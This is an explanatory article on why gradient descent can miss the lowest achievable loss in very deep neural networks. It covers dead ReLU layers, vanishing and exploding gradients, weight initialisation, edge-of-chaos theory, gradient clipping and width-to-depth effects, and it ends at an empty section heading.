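# Why gradient descent on very deep neural networks can fail to reach the lowest achievable loss

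## What it means for training to reach or miss the best achievable loss

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called parameters. Training searches for parameter values that make its outputs match a set of examples. It almost always uses some form of gradient descent, which starts from random values and repeatedly moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error. Networks consist of layers, and a network with more layers can usually compute everything that one with fewer layers can. On a very deep network, however, gradient descent can stop or nearly stop at an error well above the lowest the network can achieve, while the same procedure does better on a shallower network.

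### Networks, losses and gradient descent

The simplest design, the feedforward network, alternates affine maps with activation functions. An affine map multiplies a vector by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b, and the activation function σ then acts on each entry separately. For an input x, the first hidden layer is σ(W₁x + b₁). Each later hidden layer applies the same two operations to the previous layer, with its own weights and biases, and a final affine map without an activation gives the output. Each entry of a hidden layer is a neuron. The depth L is the number of affine maps, and the width n is the number of neurons in a hidden layer. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) instead defines depth as the number of hidden layers, which is L − 1.

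Three activation functions matter most here. The ReLU is max(x, 0), and its slope is exactly zero for all negative x. The leaky ReLU is max(x, ax) for some constant a between 0 and 1, and it has no flat part. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−x)), climbs from 0 to 1. Its slope is positive everywhere but approaches zero at both ends.

A loss function measures how far an output lies from its target, for instance by the squared difference. The training loss is the average over the training examples, and the true risk is the expected loss on the distribution the examples come from. People care about the true risk, but gradient descent can only work with the training loss f. It moves from parameters w to w − h∇f(w), where h is the step size and ∇f(w) is the gradient, the vector of partial derivatives. For small h, a step lowers the loss by about h times the squared length of the gradient, so it makes almost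 no progress when the gradient is tiny and none when it is zero. Computing the full gradient is slow when there are millions of examples, so stochastic gradient descent estimates it from a small random batch.

The backpropagation algorithm computes the gradient in two passes. The forward pass computes and stores the values in every layer. The backward pass starts from the derivative of the loss with respect to the output and goes back one layer at a time, multiplying at each by the transposed weight matrix and by the slopes of the activation function at the stored values. The weight matrix and the slopes together make up the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of its values with respect to those of the layer before. The derivative for a weight near the input is a product that includes the Jacobian of every later layer, so it is zero if any of those Jacobians is zero.

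The starting values are random so that neurons in the same layer don't start out identical. If two neurons in a layer began with the same incoming and outgoing weights, they would receive the same gradients and stay identical throughout training. Drawing the values independently, from a normal distribution or uniformly from an interval, prevents this. It also makes the outcome of training random, which is why so many results in this area are statements about probabilities.

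If a loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, then gradient descent with a small enough constant step size is guaranteed to shrink the distance to the unique best setting geometrically. This theorem does not cover neural networks. Squared error is convex in the network's output, but the output is not a linear function of the parameters, so the loss need not be convex in the parameters. For example, the two-layer network w₂w₁x with no activation function, trained on the single example x = 1 with target 1, has loss (w₁w₂ − 1)². This loss is 0 at (1, 1) and at (−1, −1) but 1 at the point halfway between them, where a convex loss could not be above 0.

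### The infimum and the best constant

The infimum of the loss is its greatest lower bound over all parameter settings of a given architecture. If some setting attains the infimum, the infimum is also a minimum, and the setting is a minimiser. The function exp(−x) has infimum 0 but no minimiser, because it gets arbitrarily close to 0 as x grows but never equals it. Gradient descent with step size h increases x by h·exp(−x) at each step, so after k steps, for large k, x is near log(hk) and the function's value is near 1/(hk). Reaching the infimum must therefore mean that the loss converges to it, whether or not the parameters converge, and missing it means that some gap remains however long training runs.

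A second reference point is the best constant loss, the lowest loss available to a predictor that ignores its input. For example, a dataset might have inputs 0, 1, 2, 3 and targets 1, 2, 3, 6. The targets have mean 3, so the average squared error of a constant prediction c is (c − 3)² plus the variance of the targets. The best choice is c = 3, which leaves a loss equal to the variance, (4 + 1 + 0 + 9)/4 = 3.5. Under absolute error, the best constant is a median of the targets, and the best constant loss is 1.5.

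A ReLU network with L = 2 and n = 2 can compute the function 1 + max(x, 0) + 2·max(x − 2, 0), which passes through all four points. The infimum of the training loss for this architecture is therefore 0, and it is a minimum because the network attains it. If the output stops depending on the input, the loss can be no lower than 3.5, and several of the failures below leave the network at exactly that loss.

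If the targets contain noise, no predictor gets the expected squared error below the variance of the noise, so the infimum of the true risk is positive. A proof that the risk does not converge to zero then doesn't show that training misses the infimum, as Do, Jentzen and Riekert (2025) point out about earlier results in *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*. They compare the risk with its infimum instead. A separate complication arises if the average target is the same for every input. The best constant is then the best predictor of any kind, so a network that ignores its input can still reach the infimum. Do and colleagues exclude this case by assumption and note that their conclusions are false without that assumption.

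### Why extra layers need not raise the infimum

A sufficiently wide ReLU network can represent any function that a shallower one can, so if it trains to a higher loss, the cause is not an inability to represent as good a function. To see this, take the trained shallow network and insert another hidden layer with the identity matrix as its weights and zero biases. The inputs to this layer have already been through a ReLU, so they are non-negative, and max(v, 0) = v for each of them. The new layer therefore copies its input. In the example above, the two hidden neurons hold max(x, 0) and max(x − 2, 0), and any number of further layers of width 2 can pass these values to the same output formula, so a training loss of 0 is achievable at every depth from 2 upwards.

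This requires each added layer to have at least as many neurons as the layer it copies. The restriction matters because at width 1 no depth is enough to fit the four points. The graph of a ReLU network of width 1 has at most one sloping stretch with flat parts on either side, whereas the targets rise by 1, 1 and then 3. Copying raw inputs, which may be negative, takes more neurons. Petersen and Zech use the identity x = max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0), which takes 2d neurons for d inputs. If the inputs lie in a bounded range, d neurons are enough, because a large bias can make every value positive and the next layer can subtract it. This method also works for the leaky ReLU. A sigmoid layer cannot copy exactly, but its curve is nearly straight around zero, so small incoming weights and large outgoing ones can copy bounded values to any accuracy. The infimum still does not rise with depth, but the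 deeper network may approach it without reaching it.

In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) used the copying argument to interpret their results with image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, a 56-layer network had a higher training error than a 20-layer one. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a 34-layer network had a higher training error than an 18-layer one throughout training. Overfitting cannot be the reason, since an overfitted network has a low training error and does badly on new images. The shallow network's solution, padded with copying layers, is a setting of the deep network that has a lower training error than the one training found, so the optimisation is the cause. This conclusion does not require knowing the infimum.

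The kind of fault is harder to identify. Kaiming He and colleagues checked that the gradients in their deep networks had healthy sizes, and conjectured that the networks were converging exponentially slowly. But we can't tell from a finite training run whether a network is converging slowly or would never reach the lowest achievable loss.

### Four kinds of failure

The gradient may be exactly zero from the start. Petersen and Zech give the example max(b − max(x, 0), 0), with b as the only parameter. If b is negative, the output is 0 for every x and stays 0 under any small change to b, so the derivative is zero and gradient descent never moves b. The same can happen to an entire layer of a large network. Later layers then receive a constant input, and training can only change the constant that the network outputs. Cheridito, Jentzen and Rossmannek (2020), in *Non-convergence of stochastic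 gradient descent in the training of deep neural networks*, prove that if the weights and biases of a hidden layer after the first in a ReLU network are all negative, they stay negative throughout training. The risk then never falls below that of the best constant, so training misses the best achievable loss by at least a fixed margin.

A gradient that is tiny but not zero makes training very slow. The slope of the sigmoid is at most 1/4, so in a chain of 20 sigmoids with weights of 1, the derivative of the output with respect to the first bias is at most 4⁻²⁰, or about 10⁻¹². With a step size of 1 and a loss that changes about as fast as the output, that bias needs about a trillion steps to move by one unit. Such a network may well reach the infimum if it trains for long enough, which is a success in the limit of infinitely many steps but a failure for anyone with a finite computer.

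Gradient descent can also stop at a point even though better settings exist elsewhere. At a local minimum, no nearby setting has a lower loss. At a saddle point the gradient is also zero, but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. For example, (w₁w₂ − 1)² has a saddle at (0, 0), where the loss falls if both weights increase together and rises if they move in opposite directions. Gradient descent that starts exactly there stays there, but a slight disturbance, such as the randomness of stochastic gradients, is usually enough to move it away. Saddles therefore tend to slow training, whereas a local minimum can determine the final loss, which may be negligibly or far above the infimum. A dead network whose constant output is already the best constant is also at a local minimum, and a perfectly flat one. It deserves separate treatment because random initialization put it there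 before descent began.

The parameters may also diverge to infinity. Training can still succeed when this happens, as exp(−x) shows, and if an architecture has no minimiser, the loss can approach its infimum only in this way. Training fails if the loss levels off above the infimum or approaches it too slowly to be useful.

### What "with probability tending to one" ranges over

Because the initialization is random, a theorem about failure has to state how likely failure is. Do and colleagues prove two versions. In the weaker one, the architecture is fixed, and the true risk stays above its infimum at every step with a probability greater than zero, which could be as small as one in a billion. The stronger version concerns an infinite sequence of architectures, each with its own infimum and probability of failure. These probabilities approach 1 along the sequence, but none of them has to equal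 1. Without a rate of convergence, the limit also doesn't determine the probability of failure at 50 or 5,000 layers. The risk can be above the infimum by any amount, so this statement alone would allow the gap to shrink along the sequence.

The probability of failure depends on how depth and width change along the sequence of networks. In a simplified model where each layer independently has a chance q of blocking training, the probability that at least one of L layers does so is 1 − (1 − q)^L. If q is 1 per cent, this is 63 per cent for 100 layers and more than 99.99 per cent for 1,000. Cheridito and colleagues derive a bound of essentially this form, in which q falls extremely fast as layers get wider. Failure becomes certain in the limit if depth grows while width stays fixed, but the same expression goes to zero if width grows while depth stays fixed.

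Training from N independent starts and keeping the best result fails only if all N attempts fail, which in the model happens with probability [1 − (1 − q)^L]^N. Ten starts reduce the probability of failure for 100 layers from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent, but make almost no difference for 1,000 layers.

The number of training steps raises the same issue. If the error of an L-layer network after T steps were exp(−T/2^L), it would approach 0 as T increased with L fixed, but approach 1 as L increased with T fixed. It would then be true both that every network trains successfully and that sufficiently deep networks fail. Which result a theorem gives depends on which limit is taken first.

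Cheridito and colleagues cover both orders of limits in a single theorem. Their procedure trains a ReLU network from N random starts, keeps the parameters with the lowest loss on the data, and measures the true risk by absolute error. If the amount of data and the number of restarts go to infinity for each architecture before depth and width grow, the expected error goes to zero. If the number of restarts is fixed before the architecture grows, there are sequences of ever deeper and wider networks on which the error stays above a positive constant, regardless of the amount of data or the number of training steps. In the sequences they construct, depth grows much faster than width. The convergence in the first case does not require any gradient steps, because among unlimited random starts some are already close to the target.

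## How gradients vanish or explode as layers are added

The backward pass multiplies the gradient by one Jacobian per layer. If these Jacobians typically shrink the gradient, it vanishes, meaning its size falls exponentially with the number of layers. If they typically stretch it, the gradient explodes, meaning its size grows exponentially.

### The gradient as a product of Jacobians

Write zₗ = Wₗyₗ₋₁ + bₗ for the values that enter the activation functions of layer l, and yₗ = σ(zₗ) for the values that leave them, with y₀ = x. Let δₗ be the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to zₗ. A small change in an entry of zₗ changes the matching entry of yₗ by that amount times the slope σ′, and the weights Wₗ₊₁ carry the change on to the next layer. The chain rule therefore gives

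δₗ = DₗWₗ₊₁ᵀ δₗ₊₁,

where Dₗ is the diagonal matrix of the slopes at zₗ. Repeating this from the output back to the first layer gives

δ₁ = (D₁W₂ᵀ)(D₂W₃ᵀ) ⋯ (D_{L−1}W_Lᵀ) δ_L.

Each of the L − 1 brackets is the transposed Jacobian of one layer's z with respect to the previous layer's z. The derivative for a single weight is the entry of δₗ for the neuron the weight leads to, times the entry of yₗ₋₁ for the neuron it comes from. Its size therefore depends on both the forward and backward signals.

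In the earlier chain of sigmoids, with one neuron per layer, each bracket is a single number, the weight times the slope. The slope is at most 1/4, so with weights of 1, ten layers shrink the gradient by a factor of at least 4¹⁰, or about a million. If the biases are zero, the values in the chain settle near 0.66, where the slope is 0.225, and ten such layers shrink the gradient by a factor of about three million.

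Weights of 4 cancel the 1/4 only when neurons are at the steepest point of the sigmoid, and larger weights push them towards its flat ends. With weights of 4 and zero biases, the values settle near 0.98, where the slope is 0.019, so the factor per layer is 0.076, which is smaller than with weights of 1. With weights of 8 it is 0.003. The general reason, given in *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1996), is that for a fixed non-zero incoming value, the slope falls faster than the weight grows, so their product goes to zero. Suitable biases can hold a neuron at the steepest point, but only for particular inputs.

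In a deep network, the gradient can vanish or explode even if each layer scales it by a factor close to 1. A factor of 0.9 per layer leaves about 0.00003 of the gradient after 100 layers, while a factor of 1.1 makes it about 14,000 times larger. Factors of 0.99 and 1.01 are harmless over 100 layers, where they multiply the gradient by about 0.37 and 2.7, but over 1,000 layers they multiply it by about 0.00004 and 21,000.

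With wider layers, the factors are matrices. If every Jacobian multiplies the length of any vector by at most some η < 1, then δ₁ is at most η^(L−1) times as long as δ_L, so the gradient must vanish as layers are added. Explosion has no equally simple guarantee, because a matrix can stretch vectors in some directions and shrink them in others, and the gradient may lie in a direction that shrinks.

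### Why recurrent networks are a harder case

Researchers first noticed the problem in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and feed their hidden values back into themselves. Unrolled over 100 time steps, such a network is a 100-layer network with the same weights in every layer. Hochreiter (1991) found that these networks take so long to learn to use inputs from the distant past because the error signal usually decays exponentially as it travels back through the time steps. He reported this in *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen*, his diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi published a very similar analysis in 1994.

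Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) show in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* that gradients vanish whenever the recurrent matrix stretches every vector by a factor of less than 1/γ, where γ is an upper bound on the slope of the activation. This threshold is 4 for the sigmoid and 1 for tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and has slope 1 at zero. They state the condition in terms of the matrix's largest eigenvalue, but their proof uses its norm, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector and can be larger than the largest eigenvalue.

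Applying the same matrix at every layer makes exponential growth or shrinkage hard to avoid. For example, suppose a matrix multiplies the first coordinate by 1.1 and the second by 0.9. After 100 applications, the first coordinate has grown by a factor of about 14,000 and the second has shrunk almost to zero. Multiplying the matrix by a constant cannot fix both. If each layer instead rotates the vector by a new random angle before applying the matrix, the vector stretches at some layers and shrinks at others. The average change in the logarithm of its length is exactly zero, and after 100 layers the length is usually within a factor of about four of its starting value.

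At the start of training, a feedforward network resembles the second case because each layer has its own random matrix. Sussillo and Abbott (2014) use this in *Random Walk Initialization for Training Very Deep Feedforward Networks* to argue that very deep feedforward networks are easier to train than work on recurrent networks suggested. Scaling the random weights correctly removes the exponential trend, leaving a random fluctuation that is smaller in wider layers.

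### Choosing the variance of the weights

Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, derived such a scale for activations like tanh that have slope 1 at zero. They assumed the values are small enough for the activation to act like the identity. Suppose a layer has n_in inputs and n_out outputs, and its weights are independent with mean zero and variance v. Each output is a sum of n_in products of a weight and an input. The products are uncorrelated and each has variance v times the mean square of the input, so the layer multiplies the signal's variance by n_in·v. In the backward pass, each entry of the gradient is a sum over the n_out outgoing weights, so the layer multiplies the gradient's variance by n_out·v.

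The forward signal therefore stays constant only if v = 1/n_in, and the backward signal only if v = 1/n_out. A layer can meet both conditions only if it has as many outputs as inputs, so Glorot and Bengio chose the compromise v = 2/(n_in + n_out). The common practice at the time was to draw weights uniformly between −1/√n_in and 1/√n_in, which gives them a variance of 1/(3n_in). With layers of equal width, this divides the gradient's variance by 3 at every layer, so the gradient's typical size falls by a factor of 243 over ten layers.

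In their experiments with five hidden layers of tanh neurons, the new rule cut the test error from 27.15 to 15.60 per cent on a synthetic shape-recognition task, but only from 1.76 to 1.64 per cent on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They also found that with the old rule, δₗ shrank towards the input as expected, but the weight gradients were about the same size in every layer, because the forward signal shrinks in the opposite direction. If every layer multiplies variances by r, the signal entering layer l has passed through l − 1 layers and the gradient reaching it through L − l, so the variance of the weight gradient is proportional to r^(L−1) in every layer. When r is below 1, all the weight gradients therefore shrink together as the network gets deeper. The bias gradients equal δₗ, so they still shrink towards the input.

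The ReLU needs a different constant, which *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) derived. If the weights are symmetric around zero and the biases are zero, then z is also symmetric around zero. The ReLU sets the negative half to zero and leaves the positive half unchanged, so the mean square of its output is half the variance of z. Each layer then multiplies the variance by n_in·v/2, and keeping it constant requires v = 2/n_in. The same factor of 2 appears in the backward pass because the slope is 0 or 1 with equal probability, which halves the squared gradient on average. For a leaky ReLU with slope a on the negative side, the required v is 2/((1 + a²)n_in).

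Satisfying either the forward or the backward condition is enough. With v = 2/n_in, each layer multiplies the variance of the gradient by n_out/n_in. When these factors are multiplied across all layers, the intermediate widths cancel, leaving the ratio of the last width to the first, which does not grow exponentially with depth.

If a ReLU network's initial weights have variance 1/n_in, the signal loses half its variance at each layer. Its typical size shrinks by a factor of about 2,000 over 22 layers and about 33,000 over 30. Kaiming He and colleagues trained ReLU networks of both depths on ImageNet, comparing Glorot and Bengio's initialization rule with their own, which corrects the size of the gradient. At 22 layers both rules worked, although the error began to fall sooner with the new one. At 30 layers the network learned only with the new rule, but it ended with a top-1 error of 38.56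 per cent, compared with 33.82 per cent for a 14-layer network.

These variance calculations apply only before training starts, because after the first updates the weights are no longer independent of the signals that pass through them.

### The infinite-width theory and the edge of chaos

A signal can keep its size and still lose its content. The theory of random networks with infinitely wide layers makes this precise by following two inputs at once. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, consider networks whose weights have variance g/n and whose biases have variance β. Each entry of zₗ is a sum of many independent terms, so it is approximately normal, and in a very wide layer the average over neurons is close to the expected value. If qₗ is the mean square of the entries of zₗ, then

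qₗ = g·E[σ(√qₗ₋₁ Z)²] + β,

where Z is a standard normal variable and E is the expectation. For tanh, q settles at a fixed value q* that does not depend on the input, often within about four layers.

The second map follows the correlation c between the z values that two inputs produce. Once both have mean square q*, it is

cₗ = (g·E[σ(U)σ(V)] + β)/q*,

where U and V are normal variables with variance q* and correlation cₗ₋₁. Two identical inputs stay identical, so c = 1 is always a fixed point. What happens to two inputs that are merely similar depends on the slope of the map at c = 1, which is

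χ₁ = g·E[σ′(√q* Z)²].

This number, χ₁, is also the average factor by which one layer multiplies the squared length of a small random change, because the slopes multiply the squared entries of the change by σ′² and the random weights multiply the mean square by g. If χ₁ is below 1, nearby inputs converge as they pass through the layers, which Poole and colleagues call the ordered phase. If χ₁ is above 1, nearby inputs move apart, which is the chaotic phase. The boundary χ₁ = 1 is the edge of chaos.

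Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, showed that χ₁ also determines how gradients change in the backward pass. In a network of constant width, each layer multiplies the mean squared gradient by χ₁, so gradients vanish in the ordered phase, explode in the chaotic phase and keep their size at the boundary between them. Their derivation assumes that the weights in the backward pass are independent of those in the forward pass, although they are the same weights. But in random tanh networks with 240 layers of width 300, the measured gradients still grew and shrank exponentially at close to the predicted rates. In the simplest case, tanh with zero biases and g below 1, the signal shrinks toward zero, where tanh has slope 1, so χ₁ equals g. If g = 0.81, each layer multiplies the length of the gradient by √0.81 = 0.9, the same factor as in the earlier example.

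In the ordered phase, the difference 1 − c shrinks like χ₁^l = exp(−l/ξ), where ξ = −1/log χ₁ is the depth scale. ξ is 9.5 layers for χ₁ = 0.9 and about 100 layers for χ₁ = 0.99, and it goes to infinity at the edge. At depths many times ξ, all inputs produce practically the same values. In the chaotic phase, c also converges, but to a value below 1 that is the same for every pair of distinct inputs, so two images of the same digit end up as dissimilar as images of different digits. A similar formula, with the slopes taken at the limiting correlation, gives the depth scale of this convergence.

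Schoenholz and colleagues tested whether the depth scale predicts which networks can learn. They trained networks with 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with many values of g, and found that training worked up to a depth of about 6ξ. This limit is about 57 layers for χ₁ = 0.9 and about 600 for χ₁ = 0.99. They found the factor of 6 empirically and could not explain it. Deeper networks learned too slowly to be useful, but the longest of these runs was 14,000 steps, so they might eventually have learned with more training.

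*Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023) concludes that initializing a network at the edge of chaos is necessary but not sufficient for the best trainability. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026) notes that the distance between inputs is preserved exactly only where the network is linear, and that at finite width the edge moves to a larger weight variance.

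The theory of Schoenholz and colleagues does not cover the ReLU, because q need not settle at a fixed value, but the two maps are easy to work out for He initialisation. The variance stays constant and χ₁ is 1. If the angle between the signals from two inputs is θ, the cosine of the angle after the next layer is [sin θ + (π − θ)cos θ]/π. This is larger than cos θ unless the two signals already point the same way. Two inputs that start at right angles have a cosine of 0.87 after ten layers and 0.996 after 100. The inputs still become harder to tell apart, but one minus the cosine falls only like 1/l² with depth l, instead of exponentially.

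### Small gradients and gradients that do not depend on the input

A gradient can be tiny even when the network preserves all the information about its inputs. If every layer rotates its input and multiplies it by 0.9, then 100 layers shrink both the signal and its gradient to about 0.00003 of their original size, but the angle between any two inputs is unchanged. Rescaling the initial weights completely fixes the shrinkage in this network.

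In the opposite failure, the gradients are large enough to learn from, but they differ between examples only by a multiplier. If the last hidden layer has the same values for all four training examples from before, with targets 1, 2, 3 and 6, the output is a constant c. With squared error, the gradient for each example is 2(c − target) times a vector that all the examples share. When c reaches the mean target of 3, the multipliers are 4, 2, 0 and −6. Three of the gradients are far from zero, but the four add up to zero, so training stops at a loss of 3.5, the lowest that a constant output can achieve. In an actual network, the hidden values differ very slightly between inputs, so a small gradient remains and training continues extremely slowly.

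Schoenholz and colleagues show that in the chaotic phase, the covariance between the gradients of two inputs decays backward through the layers, even as each gradient explodes. It decays with the same depth scale ξ as the forward correlation. A step that lowers the loss on one image then has an almost random effect on the loss on a similar one.

Dropout, which sets randomly chosen neurons to zero during training, makes it possible to separate the two failures. It makes even two copies of the same input diverge, so it removes the edge of chaos and keeps ξ finite, but the weights can still be scaled so that the gradient keeps its size. Dropping just 1 per cent of the neurons limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers, close to the limit predicted from ξ, whereas such networks would be trainable at any depth if only the gradient's size mattered. This is good evidence that the limit in these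 networks comes from the loss of information about the inputs, not from the size of the gradient.

### Why a larger step size does not cure vanishing

If all gradients were too small by the same factor, a larger step size could compensate, at least until the weights had grown. It cannot compensate when some layers have much smaller gradients than others. Suppose the loss is ½(u² + s²v²), where u stands for a parameter near the output, v stands for one near the input, and the sensitivity s is 0.001. A step of size h multiplies u by 1 − h and v by 1 − h·s². If h is above 2, u grows without bound. With h = 1, u reaches its best value in one step, but v needs about 690,000 steps to halve. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber likewise point out that raising the learning rate in recurrent networks does not change the ratio between long-range and short-range error signals.

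A separate step size for each parameter removes this obstacle. Glorot and Bengio tried two such methods on tanh networks with the old initialisation. Both helped, but less than the better initialisation did. Schoenholz and colleagues also trained with RMSProp, which divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient, and found roughly the same limit of 6ξ. Rescaling a gradient cannot restore information about the inputs that the layers have removed.

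### What gradient clipping fixes

Exploding gradients have a simpler remedy called gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a set threshold to that threshold without changing its direction. Pascanu and colleagues use a recurrent network with one neuron and no activation function to explain why this helps. If the neuron starts at 1 and its recurrent weight is w, its value after 50 time steps is w⁵⁰, whose derivative is 50w⁴⁹. This derivative is about 0.29 at w = 0.9 but about 5,300 at w = 1.1, so the loss can have a nearly flat region next to a steep wall. If the loss changes about as fast as the output, an update with a step size of 0.01 moves w by about 53 at the wall and undoes all the training so far. With a threshold of 1, the same update moves w by only 0.01.

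Gradient clipping lowered the training loss of recurrent networks on three collections of polyphonic music. The largest drop was on MuseData, from 8.25 to 6.54. Because the training loss fell, clipping helped optimisation and did not merely reduce overfitting.

Clipping does not change a gradient that is already below the threshold, so it cannot correct vanishing. *Machine Learning* (2025) therefore recommends it only for explosion. For both problems, it suggests changes to the initialisation, the scaling of the inputs and the architecture, such as adding residual connections. Vanishing is also harder to detect than explosion. An exploding gradient is obvious from its length, but as *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) points out, a derivative near zero may mean either that the network has failed to learn a dependence or that the data contain none.

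Clipping also leaves the gradients uneven across layers. If the gradient is 10,000 in the first layer and 1 in the last, clipping with a threshold of 1 reduces them to about 1 and 0.0001, so the last layer almost stops learning.

Pascanu and colleagues tested gradient clipping on a task in which a network reads a long string of symbols and must report the order of two that appeared near the beginning and in the middle. For sequences longer than 20 symbols, stochastic gradient descent failed with or without clipping. When they added a penalty on changes in the gradient's size as it passes back through the time steps, the network solved the task in every trial, for sequences of up to 200 symbols.

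## Why a signal that is stable on average still shrinks in narrow deep networks

He initialisation keeps the mean squared signal constant from layer to layer at any width. Yet a network with 100 layers of width 2, leaky ReLU activations of slope 0.1 and He initialisation typically shrinks its input to about 2 × 10⁻³⁶ of its original size. The mean stays constant because it is taken over every network that the random initialisation could produce, including a few with enormous outputs, but the network someone trains is almost never one of those few.

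### A constant mean and a shrinking product

Suppose each layer independently multiplies the squared signal by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. Each factor has mean 1, so the product has mean 1 at every depth. But a typical 100-layer network has about 50 factors of each kind, and 1.5⁵⁰ × 0.5⁵⁰ is about 6 × 10⁻⁷. More than half of the mean comes from networks with at least 75 factors of 1.5, which occur about once in 3.5 million. With exactly 75 of them, the product is about 480,000.

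Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the average of many independent terms settles near their mean. Here the mean logarithm of a factor is ½ log 1.5 + ½ log 0.5 = −0.144, so the product typically behaves like exp(−0.144L) after L layers. The logarithm curves downwards, so the mean logarithm of a positive random factor is below the logarithm of its mean, unless the factor is constant. A random factor with mean 1 therefore has a negative mean logarithm, and a long product of such factors shrinks towards zero.

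A randomly initialised layer multiplies the squared length of its incoming signal by a factor of this kind. Consider a leaky ReLU network of constant width n, with no biases and independent normal weights. Given the incoming signal, the n entries of zₗ are independent normal variables with variance proportional to the signal's squared length. The factor is therefore an average of n independent terms, each proportional to σ(Z)² for a standard normal Z. Its distribution is the same for every direction of the incoming signal, so the factors of different layers are independent.

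He initialisation gives the factor a mean of exactly 1. Its variance is C/n, where C is the variance of σ(Z)² divided by the square of its mean. For the ReLU, σ(Z)² has mean 1/2 and mean square 3/2, so C = (3/2 − 1/4)/(1/4) = 5. If the variance is small, the mean logarithm of a factor with mean 1 is about minus half its variance, or −C/(2n). This factor multiplies the squared length, so the logarithm of the length falls by half as much, about C/(4n) per layer. After L layers, the signal has typically shrunk by a factor of exp(CL/(4n)), which depends on depth and width only through the ratio L/n.

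### The sum of reciprocal widths

The same calculation shows how much the signal varies across possible networks. In a ReLU network of width n, the square of each layer's factor has mean 1 + 5/n. After 100 layers, the squared signal still has mean 1, but its square has mean about 130 (1.05¹⁰⁰) at width 100 and about 4 × 10¹⁷ (1.5¹⁰⁰) at width 10.

Hanin (2018), in *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?*, proved a result of this form for gradients. It covers ReLU networks with hidden layers of any widths, whose independent weights have a distribution symmetric around zero and the He variance. The quantity of interest is an entry of the input-output Jacobian, the derivative of one output with respect to one input. Its mean square is exactly 1 divided by the number of inputs, at every depth and width. Its mean fourth power, however, grows exponentially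 in

β = 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + ⋯ + 1/n_{L−1},

the sum of the reciprocals of the hidden widths. (This β has nothing to do with the bias variance in the infinite-width theory.) If all the hidden layers have the same width n, then β is (L − 1)/n, or about L/n.

For normal weights, Hanin's bounds place the growth between exp(β/2) and exp(18β). A later theorem in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* (Hanin and Nica, 2018) gives the whole distribution of the length of the vector produced by applying the Jacobian to any fixed input direction. If the layers are wide and β is moderate, the logarithm of the squared length, rescaled to have mean 1, is approximately normal with mean −5β/2 and variance 5β. The mean fourth power of the length then grows like exp(5β). The shape of the weight distribution hardly matters, because beyond the variance only its fourth moment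 affects the result, and only through the first layer.

When depth equals width, β is about 1. The typical length is then exp(−1.25), or 0.29, times the root-mean-square length, and individual networks commonly differ from that typical length by a factor of three in either direction. The infinite-width theory doesn't capture either effect because it takes width to infinity first. Hanin and Nica point out that the two limits do not commute. The logarithm goes to zero if width grows at fixed depth, falls without bound if depth grows at fixed width, and converges to a normal distribution with a finite spread only if both grow together.

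More recent work on random networks also finds that the ratio of depth to width matters. *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks* (2026) finds that each layer moves the distribution of a ReLU neuron's values away from normal by a roughly equal amount, proportional to 5/n. *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (2026) describes earlier work showing that deviations from the theory build up sooner in recurrent networks, after a number of time steps proportional to √n, compared with a number of layers proportional to n in feedforward networks. The case in which depth and width both go to infinity "remains largely open", according to *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026).

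### Annealed and quenched gradients

Large fluctuations can harm training in two ways, which Hanin calls annealed and quenched. In the annealed case, the squared derivatives vary so much from one random start to another that a step size that suits one start is far too large or too small for the next. One must then tune the step size after seeing the start, which is a mild problem if all the derivatives within each network are of similar size. In the quenched case, the squared derivatives vary over orders of magnitude within a single network, across its pairs of inputs and outputs, so no single step size suits all the parameters.

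Hanin proves that a family of ReLU networks avoids both problems if β stays bounded as depth grows, and suffers from both otherwise. In this theorem, each deeper network keeps the existing layer widths and adds another. If every layer has the same fixed width, β grows without bound. It also grows without bound for widths 1, 2, 3 and so on, but only logarithmically with depth. For widths 1, 4, 9 and so on, β never exceeds 1.65. Redesigning the whole network for each depth requires much less width, since β stays near 1 when every layer is as wide as the network is deep.

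For a fixed number of layers and neurons, β is smallest when all the hidden layers have the same width. Hanin and Rolnick (2018) tested this on MNIST in *How to Start Training*. They compared networks of constant width 15 or 20 with networks that had layers of width 30 and width 10, arranged in three ways (alternating, wide half first, narrow half first). The measure was the number of epochs, or passes through the training data, each network took to reach 20 per cent accuracy, twice the rate of guessing. They used He initialisation throughout and averaged each data point over 100 random starts.

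At any depth, the mixed networks have the same β as the network of width 15, because 1/30 + 1/10 = 2/15. These four networks started at similar speeds. The network of width 20 has as many neurons as the mixed ones but a lower β, and it started faster at every depth. When Hanin and Rolnick plotted the number of epochs against β, the five designs fell close to a single curve. In a separate comparison where width equalled depth, a 100-layer network started faster than a 10-layer one, so depth alone did not cause the delay.

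These experiments measure only how soon training starts to make progress, not the final loss. The mechanism is also partly conjecture, because Hanin's theorem covers only the Jacobian, and a weight's gradient also depends on the forward signal. Hanin and Rolnick suggest that very small activations leave the next layer's weights near their random starting values, while very large ones change those weights so much that they are effectively random again.

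### The Lyapunov exponent of a leaky ReLU network

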